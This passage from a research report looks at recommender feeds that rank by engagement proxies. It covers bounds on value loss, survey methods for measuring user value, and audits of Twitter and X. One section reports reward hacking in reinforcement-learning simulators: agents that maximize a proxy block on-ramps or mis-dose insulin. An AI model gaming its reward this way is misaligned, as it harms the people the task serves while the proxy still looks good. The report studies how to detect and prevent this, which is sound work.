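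As a rule of thumb, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting a smaller share of candidates than √(1/r² − 1) can be counterproductive. That threshold is just under half if r = 0.9 and 14% if r = 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require an r of 0.99995. No feed could follow this rule, since X picks from about 1,700 posts with far weaker proxies, and for any r below 0.71 the formula gives more than 100%. The rule is also very pessimistic if errors follow a bell curve. At r = 0.99, their result for that case allows selecting one item in tens of billions before the correlation at the top disappears.

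A company would therefore like to know the tails of the error distribution in advance. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that this is impossible for general-purpose AI systems, because nobody can write down the true goal and so nobody can compute how far the measure departs from it. A platform is in a better position because it can ask viewers about the highest-scoring items. But extreme errors are rare, so even a large survey will contain few of them.

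### The range for a whole ranker

A new ranker changes how often thousands of items appear, rather than picking a single winner. We need only three numbers to bound how much this can raise or lower average value.

- r is now the correlation between proxy and value over the items that the current ranker shows, which surveys can estimate.
- g is the candidate ranker's gain on the proxy, in standard deviations of the proxy under the current ranker.
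- c is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how different the two rankers' choices are. For each item, divide how often the candidate shows it by how often the current ranker does, subtract 1 and square the result. Then average over everything the current ranker shows.

You can estimate g and c from logs. If the candidate shows half of the current feed 1.5 times as often and the other half 0.5 times as often, every squared difference is 0.25, so c = 0.25.

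The change in average value, in standard deviations of value, then lies between these two limits:

r·g − √((1 − r²)(c − g²)) and r·g + √((1 − r²)(c − g²))

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) prove the lower limit in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. The upper limit and the derivation below are original to this report.

P is the proxy and V is value, both with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the current ranker. L is how often the candidate ranker shows an item divided by how often the current ranker shows it. All averages are over what the current ranker shows.

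1. Switching rankers changes the average of any quantity X by the average of (L − 1)X. The gain on the proxy is therefore g = average of (L − 1)P, and the change in value is the average of (L − 1)V.
2. Split value into the part that the proxy predicts and the part that it misses: V = rP + √(1 − r²)·U. Here U has a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with P.
3. Split the change in exposure in the same way: L − 1 = gP + W. Here W has no correlation with P, and the average of W² is c − g².
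4. Multiply the two and average. The cross terms vanish, and the change in value is r·g + √(1 − r²) × (average of WU).
5. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product can't be larger than the product of the two root-mean-squares. The average of WU therefore lies between −√(c − g²) and +√(c − g²), which gives the range.

If g is positive, the lower limit is at or above zero when g²/c is at least 1 − r². Otherwise, a loss is still possible given the three numbers.

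The table applies the formula to a candidate with c = 0.25 and g = 0.4. The last column gives an earlier lower limit on the change in value, (g − √((1 − r²)c))/r, from Theorem 5.1 of *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024).

| r | Lower limit | Middle (r·g) | Upper limit | Lower limit in Theorem 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0 |
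| 0.2 | −0.21 | 0.08 | 0.37 | −0.45 |

Both lower limits cross zero at the same point, so the same launches count as safe under either one. When a loss is possible, the newer limit is closer to zero.

At r = 0.2, a gain of 0.4 standard deviations on the proxy could come with either a sizeable loss or a sizeable gain in value. This row isn't an extreme case, because the survey-prediction models mentioned earlier typically do no better than 0.2. The result is also sensitive to r near the break-even point. If the survey estimate of r is 0.6 ± 0.1, the lower limit could be anywhere from −0.06 to 0.07.

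The break-even condition depends on the correlation between the change in exposure and the proxy, which is g/√c, or 0.8 in this example. A gain is certain only if the squares of that correlation and r add up to at least 1. With r = 0.2, the correlation would have to be about 0.98, so the candidate would have to promote items almost exactly in proportion to their proxies and change nothing else. A real ranker also changes the mix of topics, the age of posts and the number of strangers in the feed, and each of these adds to c without necessarily adding to g.

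The middle of the range is the natural guess if those other changes are unrelated to the value that the proxy misses. It is also the result in the jointly normal case. Bait pushes the result below the middle because it gains exposure and has less value than its proxy suggests. For any values of r, g and c that can occur together, some pattern of value among the items would produce the lower limit, so no formula using only these three numbers could narrow the range.

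For drastic changes, the range is too wide to be useful. Suppose the current ranker shows every item in the bait example equally often, and the candidate shows only those with a proxy above 2. Then c is about 31, and the range runs from −3.5 to 5.6 standard deviations, while the true change is a gain of about a third of a standard deviation.

### Optimizing against a proxy in simulators

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested their theory in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The base policy, an existing way of behaving, corresponds to the current ranker. They define reward hacking as optimizing a correlated proxy and getting less true reward than the base policy does.

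In one traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. Under normal driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But when the software maximized average speed, its cars blocked the on-ramps. This sped up traffic on the highway, while the drivers stuck behind the blockage never got to work.

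They trained in each simulator in three ways. The first maximized the proxy alone. The second maximized the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √c, with the penalty's strength set by the theory at √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. The third maximized the true reward, which is impossible in practice but shows roughly what was achievable. The figures are median true rewards over five runs, and higher is better.

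| Simulator | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Maximizing the proxy alone did worse than the base policy in all five cases, while adding the penalty did better in all five. With the penalty, the software got more than 80% of the achievable improvement in traffic and insulin dosing, but only about 11% in the pandemic simulator. The proxy there entirely omitted the political damage from restrictions, and penalizing unfamiliar behaviour can't add a missing goal to the proxy.

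These results make the penalty look more effective than it would be in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths and report the one with the best true reward. Liu and colleagues object that nobody could choose the strength this way in a real system, where the true reward is unknown. The simulators also allow much heavier optimization than a typical ranking change. Their results are good evidence that a proxy can fail badly after tracking the goal under normal behaviour, but only weak evidence of how large the loss would be in a feed.

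How well the penalty works depends heavily on what it measures. A common method in chatbot training limits how far each decision departs from the base policy. In the insulin simulator, software trained this way gave only slightly less insulin at each step, but the patients' glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. This method failed to beat the base policy in either the insulin or the pandemic simulator. Penalizing changes in the situations the software reached worked better. A feed could drift in the same way if each day's ranking were only slightly more provocative than the last, so the penalty should compare what users see over weeks as well as in one session.

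Liu and colleagues train the software against the worst true reward that is compatible with r. At each stage, an adversary picks the reward function under which the current behaviour scores worst, and the software then improves its behaviour under that function. This maximizes the lower limit of the range above. In their tests, the method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty and was competitive on the true reward. The worst-case advantage is partly built in, because the method maximizes the worst case.

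A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which rules out many far-fetched possibilities. It did best when the assumption held, and its advantage shrank when the true reward depended on features missing from training. Both versions still need a value for r. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 in traffic to 0.9 in insulin dosing.

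### Stopping early

Another way to limit the damage is to stop optimizing before value starts to fall. Karwowski and colleagues explain the fall geometrically. In their picture, each possible way of behaving is a point in a many-sided solid, and proxy and value are two directions in it. Moving in the proxy's direction also raises value as long as the angle between the two is less than 90 degrees. Eventually the path reaches a face of the solid and has to continue along it. The new direction still raises the proxy, but it may lower value.

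In a feed, one limit could be the fixed number of slots on a page. At first, a ranker can gain clicks by removing items that nobody wants, which also helps users. Once those are gone, it may have to replace good articles with clickbait to gain more clicks.

Their stopping rule assumes a limit θ on the angle between proxy and value. Training ends when the proxy gained per unit of change in behaviour drops below sin θ times a constant that accounts for the proxy's scale. This closely resembles the break-even condition above. A correlation of r corresponds to an angle whose cosine is r and whose sine is √(1 − r²), the value g/√c must reach to break even. The two rules measure changes in behaviour differently, and the stopping rule checks each step of training, while the break-even condition compares the start with the finish.

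Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 experiments in small artificial worlds such as grids and decision trees. Value rose and then fell in 19.3% of them, but that figure depends on how they generated proxies and worlds, so it isn't an estimate of how often real rankers fail. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but the average loss of reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the type and size of the world. The rule stops optimization as soon as the score on any goal within the angle θ might fall, even though the scores on most of those goals would still have risen.

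*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) has a more general result, called Goldilocks' Law. However little information a proxy carries about the goal, some proxy with that little information will still improve on the status quo if the optimizer's abilities are limited tightly enough. The theorem shows only that such a proxy exists, so a company can't use it to find out whether its own proxy qualifies or how tight the limit has to be.

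### What the range leaves out

The range covers only items that the current ranker shows. For an item it never shows, calculating the ratio L would require dividing by zero, and r contains no information about the item's value. Liu and colleagues note that an unseen option could be arbitrarily bad without violating the correlation. The theory therefore doesn't apply when a platform first adds short videos to a feed of articles.

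Items cause nearly as much trouble if the current ranker shows them very rarely. Suppose a group of posts makes up one in a million of the current ranker's showings and one in a thousand of the candidate's. The group adds about 1.0 to c, which is four times the total in the worked example. Such a large increase is reasonable because the current feed contains almost no evidence about these posts.

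The range also applies only to a fixed supply of items. In the bait example, suppose the new ranker shows only items with a proxy above 2. Creators copy what succeeds, and bait doubles from 1% to 2% of all items. The overall correlation falls from 0.41 to 0.33, which an analyst might dismiss as noise, but the average value of what users see falls from 0.32 to −0.18.

A recommender can also change its users' behaviour, which Maier and colleagues describe as the standard example of a system changing the data it will later face. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation of this, each item is a number, and users are most satisfied when that number is close to their current taste. Their taste drifts towards the average of what they have already seen. The designer tests 100,000 algorithms on a simulated user whose taste drifts too slowly, and deploys the one with the best score.

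Across all 100,000 algorithms, the correlation between the test score and actual satisfaction was 0.8. The best algorithm for real users would have achieved a satisfaction of 56,539, but the one with the highest test score achieved 986, more than 98% less.

The size of that collapse depends heavily on the satisfaction formula, which awards up to 100,000 points for a perfect match but only about 100 for a miss of 0.1, so a small error about taste can eliminate almost the entire score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard the simulation as compelling evidence about practice. But a correlation of 0.8 is far higher than most platforms can hope for, and it didn't reveal the coming collapse, because the test was right about users' starting tastes and wrong only about how the recommendations would change them.

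## How can the value that engagement misses be measured?

Estimating how far a new ranker could drift requires r, the correlation between proxy and value. Engagement logs don't contain r because they don't record what users thought of the items. Platforms mostly collect that information with item-level surveys.

### From a random view to a predicted answer

The first step is to pick the views to survey at random, and small departures from randomness matter. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, about 0.5% of video views come with a question and fewer than 2% of those questions get a response, which is less than one answer per 10,000 views. Kuaishou also asks only after someone has watched for seven seconds or half the video, so the survey misses videos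 that people swipe away sooner. Suppose viewers swipe away 40% of videos early and would call 20% of those satisfying, against 70% of the rest. The survey would show 70% satisfaction when the true figure is 50%. It would also miss most of the views that are both short and low in value, which distorts r.

A team also has to choose what its survey asks. TikTok asks viewers whether they liked a video and offers "neither" as an answer, according to *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024). A separate TikTok survey asks whether the video is suitable for the platform, and people who object then pick a reason. Small changes in wording can change the results a lot. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe often got different answers from asking whether a post made the user angry than from asking whether it would make people angry. This gives a company some room to choose its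 result. According to the workshop paper, a team can try out wordings until the answers to an innocuous question justify a controversial demotion. Former employees have claimed that Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation.

The answer scale also affects the results. Several workshop participants found it hard to get anything but a 4 or 5 on five-point scales, because "worth your time" is a low standard. YouTube has dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding". Suppose users' satisfaction follows a bell curve and has a correlation of 0.5 with watch time. If satisfaction is measured with a yes-or-no question, the correlation is 0.40 when half of viewers say yes but only 0.24 when 95% do, even with the same users and videos. Correlations from different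 questions are therefore not comparable.

Then the analyst has to correct for people who don't answer. Yu and colleagues point out that the chance of receiving an "I like it" from a survey is the chance that the user answers, times the chance that someone who answers likes the video. To remove the effect of willingness to answer, they train a second model to predict each user's chance of answering. They then apply inverse propensity weighting, as with clicks and screen position. Traverse, Potter and colleagues (2020), in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, used the same idea at Google. If yᵢ is the answer of person i and pᵢ their chance of answering, the corrected average is:

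Σ(yᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ(1 / pᵢ)

Suppose a platform puts its question to 5,000 heavy users, of whom 10% answer, and 5,000 occasional users, of whom 1% answer. Of the 500 heavy users who answer, 400 are satisfied, and of the 50 occasional users, 20 are. The raw satisfaction rate is 420/550, or 76%. Weighting gives (400/0.1 + 20/0.01)/10,000 = 60%, but the standard error doubles from 1.8 to 3.6 percentage points because 50 people now represent half the audience. The correction works only for differences that the second model accounts for. If annoyed people are more likely to answer than equally active, contented people, weighting by activity won't correct the resulting bias.

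The last step is to train a model to predict how people would have answered on all the other views. Its inputs are usually the engagement predictions the ranker already makes, plus information about the user and the item. TikTok adds the predicted answers to its ranking score in the same way as predicted likes. Analysts check such a model by comparing its predictions with answers held out of training.

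The correlation of about 0.2 that one platform reported at the workshop comes from this comparison. At that level, the predictions explain about 4% of the variation in answers. A model this weak is a poor guide to whether one person will like one video, but it can still be useful over millions of views. If predictions and answers are jointly normal, the tenth of views with the highest predictions will have answers that average 0.35 standard deviations above the overall mean.

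Some of the weakness comes from the answers, as people tap the wrong button or would answer differently an hour later. Suppose the same people rated the same videos twice and their two answers had a correlation of 0.5. Even a perfect model's correlation with the answers couldn't then exceed 0.71, and a measured correlation of 0.2 would mean 0.28 with the underlying opinion. A platform can find its ceiling by asking some people twice. It should also check the model separately by topic, because workshop participants had seen the same model perform differently on cats and on politics.

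So predicted satisfaction is another proxy, and not a strong one. As the previous chapter showed, with r at 0.2, even a large gain in predicted satisfaction could come with a loss of real satisfaction, so a launch decision needs users' actual answers.

### Value at each level of the proxy

The most useful way to analyze those answers is to sort the surveyed views by the proxy, split them into ten equal groups and average the answers in each, which requires no model. The table shows the result for the bait example from the previous chapter, where bait has a high proxy and a value of −2. One column keeps bait at 1% of items, and the other raises it to 3%. Values are in standard deviations among ordinary items.

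| Items sorted by proxy | Average value, 1% bait (r = 0.41) | Average value, 3% bait (r = 0.27) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | −0.88 | −0.87 |
| 2nd | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| 3rd | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| 4th | −0.19 | −0.18 |
| 5th | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| 6th | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 7th | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 8th | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 9th | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Highest tenth | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| – from 90% to 95% | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| – from 95% to 99% | 0.82 | −0.09 |
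| – top 1% | −0.70 | −1.90 |

With 3% bait, value climbs steadily through nine groups and then drops in the tenth, the top group, which a ranker draws on most. The correlation is still positive, at 0.27, despite this drop. With 1% bait, the problem appears only when the top group is split further. Only 100 of 10,000 randomly sampled answers fall in the top 1%, so it makes sense to oversample high-proxy items and then weight the answers to correct for the oversampling.

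An internal Facebook analysis from 2020, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found a drop of this kind among posts in the top 1–2% by reach, which had fewer "good for the world" answers than average and more "bad for the world" ones. Reach isn't quite the same as engagement, and users may enjoy a post they think is bad for the world. But anyone who looked only at the overall correlation would have missed the drop.

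### Meta's interest survey

In 2026 Meta described a survey it runs on Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. It picks viewing sessions at random and asks viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from 1 to 5. Meta collects thousands of answers a day and weights them to correct for sampling and non-response.

Meta first used the survey answers to check the rules of thumb it had been using to infer interests. When those rules labelled a video as a true interest, users agreed 48.3% of the time. Meta then reduced the answers to yes or no and trained a small model, the User True Interest Survey model, to predict them, with the main ranker's predictions as inputs.

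| | Earlier rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of all labels that were right) | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision (share of "match" labels that were right) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall (share of real matches that it found) | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Meta doesn't mention it, but these three figures can all be correct only if about 39% of the surveyed videos were matches. Labelling every video "no match" would then have been right 61% of the time, slightly better than the earlier rules. The implied correlation between label and answer is 0.14 for the rules and 0.41 for the model. The model is therefore an improvement on the rules, and its correlation is about twice the workshop's typical figure, although the two aren't strictly comparable.

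The ranking system gives a modest boost to videos with a high predicted match and demotes those with a low one. Meta tested this on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2% and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta says retention also improved but doesn't say by how much.

Meta reported all of these results on its own product, without giving confidence intervals or the length of the test. The model was also trained to predict answers to the same question that produced the ratings, so the ratings were the measure most likely to improve. A different question, such as whether the video was worth the viewer's time, would have been a harder test. Still, the ratings came from people, not the model, and a drop of nearly 7% in low ratings is hard to explain if the model had learned only noise.

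Kuaishou published a similar result. In a seven-day test on two parts of its app, ranking with survey answers raised the satisfaction measure by 0.9% and 0.5%, and watch time by about half a percent. Satisfaction and engagement therefore rose together at both companies. Companies have good reason to launch and publicize such results, so these are weak evidence of how often the two conflict.

### Asking people whether they will come back

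Most survey questions are about the item the viewer has just seen. *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 paper by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, instead asks users how likely they are to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". The study collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries, along with 58,872 answers to the interest question above and 76,263 to "Was this video worth your time?". The survey could appear after any recommendation, including a skipped one, which avoids Kuaishou's problem.

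They then predicted whether each person would watch a minimum amount of video the next day. The baseline model used 28 days of history, same-day activity, the user's reaction to the video and some background information. The table shows what each survey answer added. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random person who returned than to a random person who didn't, so random guessing gives 0.5.

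| Model | Accuracy, all users | AUC, all users | AUC, users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|
| No survey | 78.0% | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| With likelihood to return | 83.0% | 0.860 | 0.700 |
| With worth your time | 78.0% | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| With interest match | 78.2% | 0.838 | 0.635 |

It is striking that a single tap adds five points of accuracy to predictions from a month of behaviour. But the question is about returning to the platform, so the answer may depend more on the person than on the video. Someone who loves the app will probably answer "very likely" after almost any video and return the next day. Such answers would help predict who returns but wouldn't identify which videos bring people back, which is the information a ranker needs.

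In Meta's comparison, the interest question added almost nothing to the prediction of retention, yet the Reels ranker that used the same question reportedly improved retention. Both can be true, because a question that adds little to predictions of who returns can still help a ranker find better videos.

Bakhshi and colleagues also argue that their measure is distinct from engagement, since its mutual information with every engagement signal is below 0.15. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A value of 0.15 is larger than it sounds, since it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between two normally distributed quantities, in the natural-logarithm units common in software.

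The live test is better evidence. A simple model predicted the survey answers, and the ranker promoted videos whose predicted chance of a positive answer was above 76% and demoted those below 38%. After 14 days, "not interested" taps had fallen by 2.6% (±1.3) and reported content by 1.36%. Sessions per user had risen by 0.030% (±0.026), or three extra sessions in 10,000, and the true effect could be close to zero. The published table lists only statistically significant changes, and none of them is in the survey answers.

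In the 2025 preprint, Bakhshi and colleagues described their measure as capturing longer-term intentions. The published version rightly makes a narrower claim, that the results concern next-day return and a two-week test and don't by themselves establish longer-run value to users.

### Using a rare signal as an anchor

Milli and colleagues estimate value without a survey. They treat it as a hidden yes-or-no variable behind everything a user does, and look for one action, which they call the anchor, whose meaning is nearly certain. On Twitter they chose the "See less often" button, and assumed that nobody who presses it on an item values that item.

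A simplified version with invented numbers shows how a rare action can be used to estimate value. Suppose users don't value half of all items and press the button on 1% of all items. Since they press it only on items they don't value, they press it on 2% of those. If they pressed it on 0.2% of the items they reposted, then a tenth of the reposted items were unvalued (0.2/2), and a reposted item has a 90% probability of being valued. The same calculation works for any other action.

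The full method needs three assumptions about the anchor.

- It carries information about value whatever else the user did.
- It comes last, so pressing it doesn't cause any of the other actions.
- Once someone has pressed it, knowing whether they also opened the item reveals nothing more about value.

The team applied this to three days of notifications that recommended tweets. The table gives the estimated probability that a user valued a notification, given each action. The team assumed a probability of 0.5 before any action.

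| Action | All actions unrelated, given value | Some actions require others | Opening also affects the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | −1.19 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watch the video | −0.48 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Reply | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Like | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Repost | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Stay over 20 seconds | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.99 |

The first model must be wrong, because a probability cannot be negative. It assumes that clicking and pressing "See less often" are unrelated once value is fixed. But people often open a notification to find out what it is and then press the button, which makes opening look like a sign of dislike. The second model accounts for users having to open a tweet before replying to it, but a click still counts against value. Only the third model, which lets opening affect the anchor, produces sensible numbers.

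The third model requires an estimate of how often people open notifications that they do and don't value. To get one, Milli and colleagues compared notifications sent at random with notifications chosen by Twitter's algorithm, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the others. They call the approach a rough heuristic. If the algorithm had been trained to get clicks, some of the extra clicks on its notifications would have nothing to do with value, but the method would still count them as value.

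The other problem is that "value" here means little more than not wanting to see less of something. A person who stays for 20 seconds because they can't look away, or replies to continue a quarrel, may never think to press the button. That may be why staying and replying score so high.

The team added the missing link because the earlier ordering of actions didn't look reasonable, and kept the third model because its ordering did. That is a weaker test than comparing the model with survey answers, which they suggest but didn't do. Facebook provides some indirect support. Negative reactions there are only about 0.5% as common as positive ones, but Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis in which ranking with a model of dislikes raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3%.

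### Surveys about the whole platform, and paid raters

An item-level survey can't detect a problem that no single item causes. Someone may rate every video four out of five and still regret spending two hours watching. User-level surveys therefore cover a session, a week or the platform in general. YouTube, for example, has asked users whether the day's home page had too many clickbait videos or too few new topics.

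Narrow survey questions detect the effects of ranking changes better than broad ones. Instagram found in a 2020 experiment that recent changes had made the bullying people reported less severe, though no less common. General satisfaction hardly changes. Facebook's 2018 rebuild of its feed around "meaningful social interactions" was one of its largest ranking changes, but the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by only 0.5%. An internal document called such sentiment measures "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

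Comparing survey answers between two rankers can also mislead. If the new ranker annoys people so much that they ignore surveys, the remaining answers will look better. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) proposes ways to adjust for this, and argues that for one of the two effects it studies, an ordinary regression on user characteristics may work as well as more complex methods.

Companies also pay people to rate items. Google has raters who follow written guidelines for search quality, and Facebook has had professionals score posts on whether they inform, connect or entertain. Raters can judge items that the current ranker never shows, and they can spend ten minutes checking whether a page copied its text. But they can't know whether a particular viewer enjoys videos about restoring old axes, and they may misjudge items that depend on context. For example, a comment that looks harmless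 to an outsider may be harassment from a former partner. Raters are better for finding bait among the top items than for estimating r.

### Language models as judges

Language models could take over some of this work. The workshop's participants agreed that generative AI would probably label quality more cheaply and quickly than people, but the recent evidence on whether it can tell what a user values is only indirect.

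*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) describes a survey of thousands of American users of a video platform. A language model labelled the interest behind each group of similar videos in a person's recent history. Over 80% of respondents said the label matched the videos very or extremely closely, and 71% were strongly interested in seeing more on the topic. The first result shows that the model can describe what people watched. The second is closer to value, but people would probably want more of most topics they had just been watching, whoever wrote the label. Two of the common errors, inferring interests from occasional viewing and including interests the user had since dropped, come from treating behaviour as preference.

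*CLEAR* (2026) reports on Instagram recommendations that match interests written in plain language. Users liked 11.55% of them, compared with 9.90% of other recommendations, and the ratio of positive to negative taps on the feed's controls was more than twice as high. But users skipped more of them within three seconds and spent less time on them. The comparison wasn't randomized, so the videos may differ in other ways, such as length. Still, a team would keep these recommendations if it judged them by likes but drop them if it judged them by dwell time.

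Neither study compares a language model's predictions of how users will rate items with the users' actual answers. Any platform that already runs surveys could easily do this. A language model's rating remains another proxy until it predicts answers the model hasn't seen better than existing predictors do, both on average and among the highest-ranked items.

### Why believe what people say over what they do?

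People say they want documentaries and then watch fights. Perhaps they do want the fights, and their survey answers describe what they would like to want. They give up time to watch but give up nothing to answer a survey, and their answers change with the wording of the question.

Companies usually reply that survey answers agree with behaviour. Li and colleagues found that people engaged more with videos they said they were satisfied with than with their average video, and Yu and colleagues report that TikTok's share of "like" answers correlates strongly with daily active users. These results show that the answers aren't random, but they don't resolve the objection. A survey matters only where it disagrees with behaviour, and agreement elsewhere can't show which is right in those cases.

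Survey answers can be useful without being more accurate than behaviour. Both measure value imperfectly, but the ranker selects items for high predicted engagement, so the top of the feed will contain many items whose engagement overstates their value. The ranker doesn't select for high survey answers, so the errors in those answers are mostly ordinary ones. A survey can therefore be the better guide to items at the top of the feed, even if it is the noisier measure across the whole catalogue.

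This advantage wears off once predicted answers enter the ranking score, because the ranker then starts to favor items that do well on the survey for reasons other than their value to users. A platform that ranks by one survey question should therefore keep another that no ranker is trained on, and use it to judge launches.

Some mistakes also affect both engagement and ratings. Someone who believes a false story may watch it to the end and rate it highly. A question asked seconds after a video also captures a momentary reaction more than a considered judgement. Asking some people again the next day would bring their answers closer to that judgement.

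Sometimes behaviour itself changes over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite a YouTube experiment that ranked trashy and sensational videos lower. After three weeks, watch time was 0.5% lower, which looked like evidence that viewers wanted those videos. After three months, it had recovered and was rising relative to watch time among users who still had the old ranking.

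## How large are the gaps that platforms and auditors have found?

### An audit of Twitter's timeline

The most careful public measurement of the gap comes from outside the platforms. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) is an audit of Twitter's engagement-based ranking in February 2023. The researchers asked users directly what they wanted to see, whereas the 2021 study led by Smitha Milli used the "See less often" button as an anchor. They preregistered the audit, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data.

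For a 2023 preprint, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets of their engagement-ranked timeline and covered the page so they couldn't read it in the meantime. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, which form the top of a chronological feed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order. They could take part up to four times, and the study collected 1,730 usable responses.

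The survey measured a tweet's value by whether people said they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter. They could answer "yes", "indifferent" or "no". These answers are fairly close to considered judgement because they are about what people want in future, although people gave them soon after reading the tweet.

| What the audit measured | Engagement-ranked minus chronological, in standard deviations |
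|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger that readers felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness that readers felt | +0.12 |
| Tweets hostile to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' view of their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-ranked timeline. For tweets overall, the audit found a large shortfall in user value, with the ranking doing only slightly better than no ranking. For political tweets, the ranking did worse than no ranking. The small overall gain must come from the rest of the feed, either because people liked the non-political tweets better or because the algorithm changed the mix of political and non-political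 tweets.

If these measures follow bell curves, switching from the chronological timeline to the engagement-ranked one would move a participant who started at the 50th percentile on either measure to the 68th for anger in the timeline and the 43rd for wanting to see its political tweets. The algorithm therefore changed the tone of the feed much more than it changed how much people wanted to see those tweets.

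The standard deviations measure how much participants' ten-tweet averages differ from one another. These averages vary less than single tweets do, so the gaps would be smaller in the item-level units used earlier for r and g. But on average 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both timelines and contributed nothing to the difference, so the gaps would be about 30% larger among tweets that appeared in only one timeline.

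The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users as a whole, and about 15% of completed surveys failed an attention check. The comparison may also understate the gap, because people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, so some of its effect is already in the chronological feed used as the baseline.

### The cost of ranking by what people say they want

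To test a remedy, the researchers also simulated a third timeline for each person, made up of the ten tweets the person most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 they had rated. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement-ranked timeline, and more happiness.

The timeline based on users' stated preferences was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it included fewer tweets from the other political side. Tweets attacking the reader's own side became rarer, while tweets attacking the other side stayed about as common. Giving people what they ask for may therefore show them less disagreement and just as much contempt for their opponents. A variant that broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility avoided much of this problem. Ties were common because users had only three possible answers, and breaking them this way made hostile tweets much less common without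 increasing tweets from the reader's own side.

The simulation uses each person's actual answers, but a platform can only predict those answers weakly, so a real ranker would get much less of the benefit. On the other hand, the engagement-based algorithm had picked about half of the 20 tweets. A platform choosing from thousands might find civil posts from the other side that people would be glad to read.

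The audit couldn't show whether people would use Twitter less with the new timeline. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment in which ranking hostile posts lower didn't reduce people's likes and shares, but they describe such results as far from conclusive.

### Do amplified posts match what users care about?

A later audit of X measured "values" in another sense, meaning what people care about in life. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024. They had a language model label the values in each post, using a psychologists' list of 19 values that includes tradition, caring and security.

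Each person's own ranking of the values had a correlation of 0.30 with how often those values appeared in posts from accounts they followed, and −0.15 with how strongly the algorithm promoted them. People tended to follow accounts that shared their values, but the algorithm tended to promote posts expressing values they ranked lower.

The second correlation differed by party, at −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a preregistered replication, it was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans, so the mismatch may not exist for Republicans.

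Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies cause the mismatch, because people reply to posts they disagree with and X gives replies a high weight. In their data, the values in posts that people reposted matched their own values fairly well (0.41 for Democrats and 0.28 for Republicans), but the values in posts they replied to hardly matched at all (−0.07 and 0.06). This fits what Milli, Belli and Hardt found, that a repost is better evidence of value than a reply. But replies made up only 6.8% of the 961 actions by 149 people in the engagement data, or about 65 replies.

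It is also unclear how much a mismatch matters to users. Someone who cares little about tradition may still enjoy a post about a village festival. The audit shows that X promotes posts that express priorities different from the user's, but this is weaker evidence of lost value than users saying they don't want to see a post.

### When the early result pointed the wrong way

Companies have also found a gap between a test's results in its first weeks and those in its later months. Value here means continued use, which is what the companies measured.

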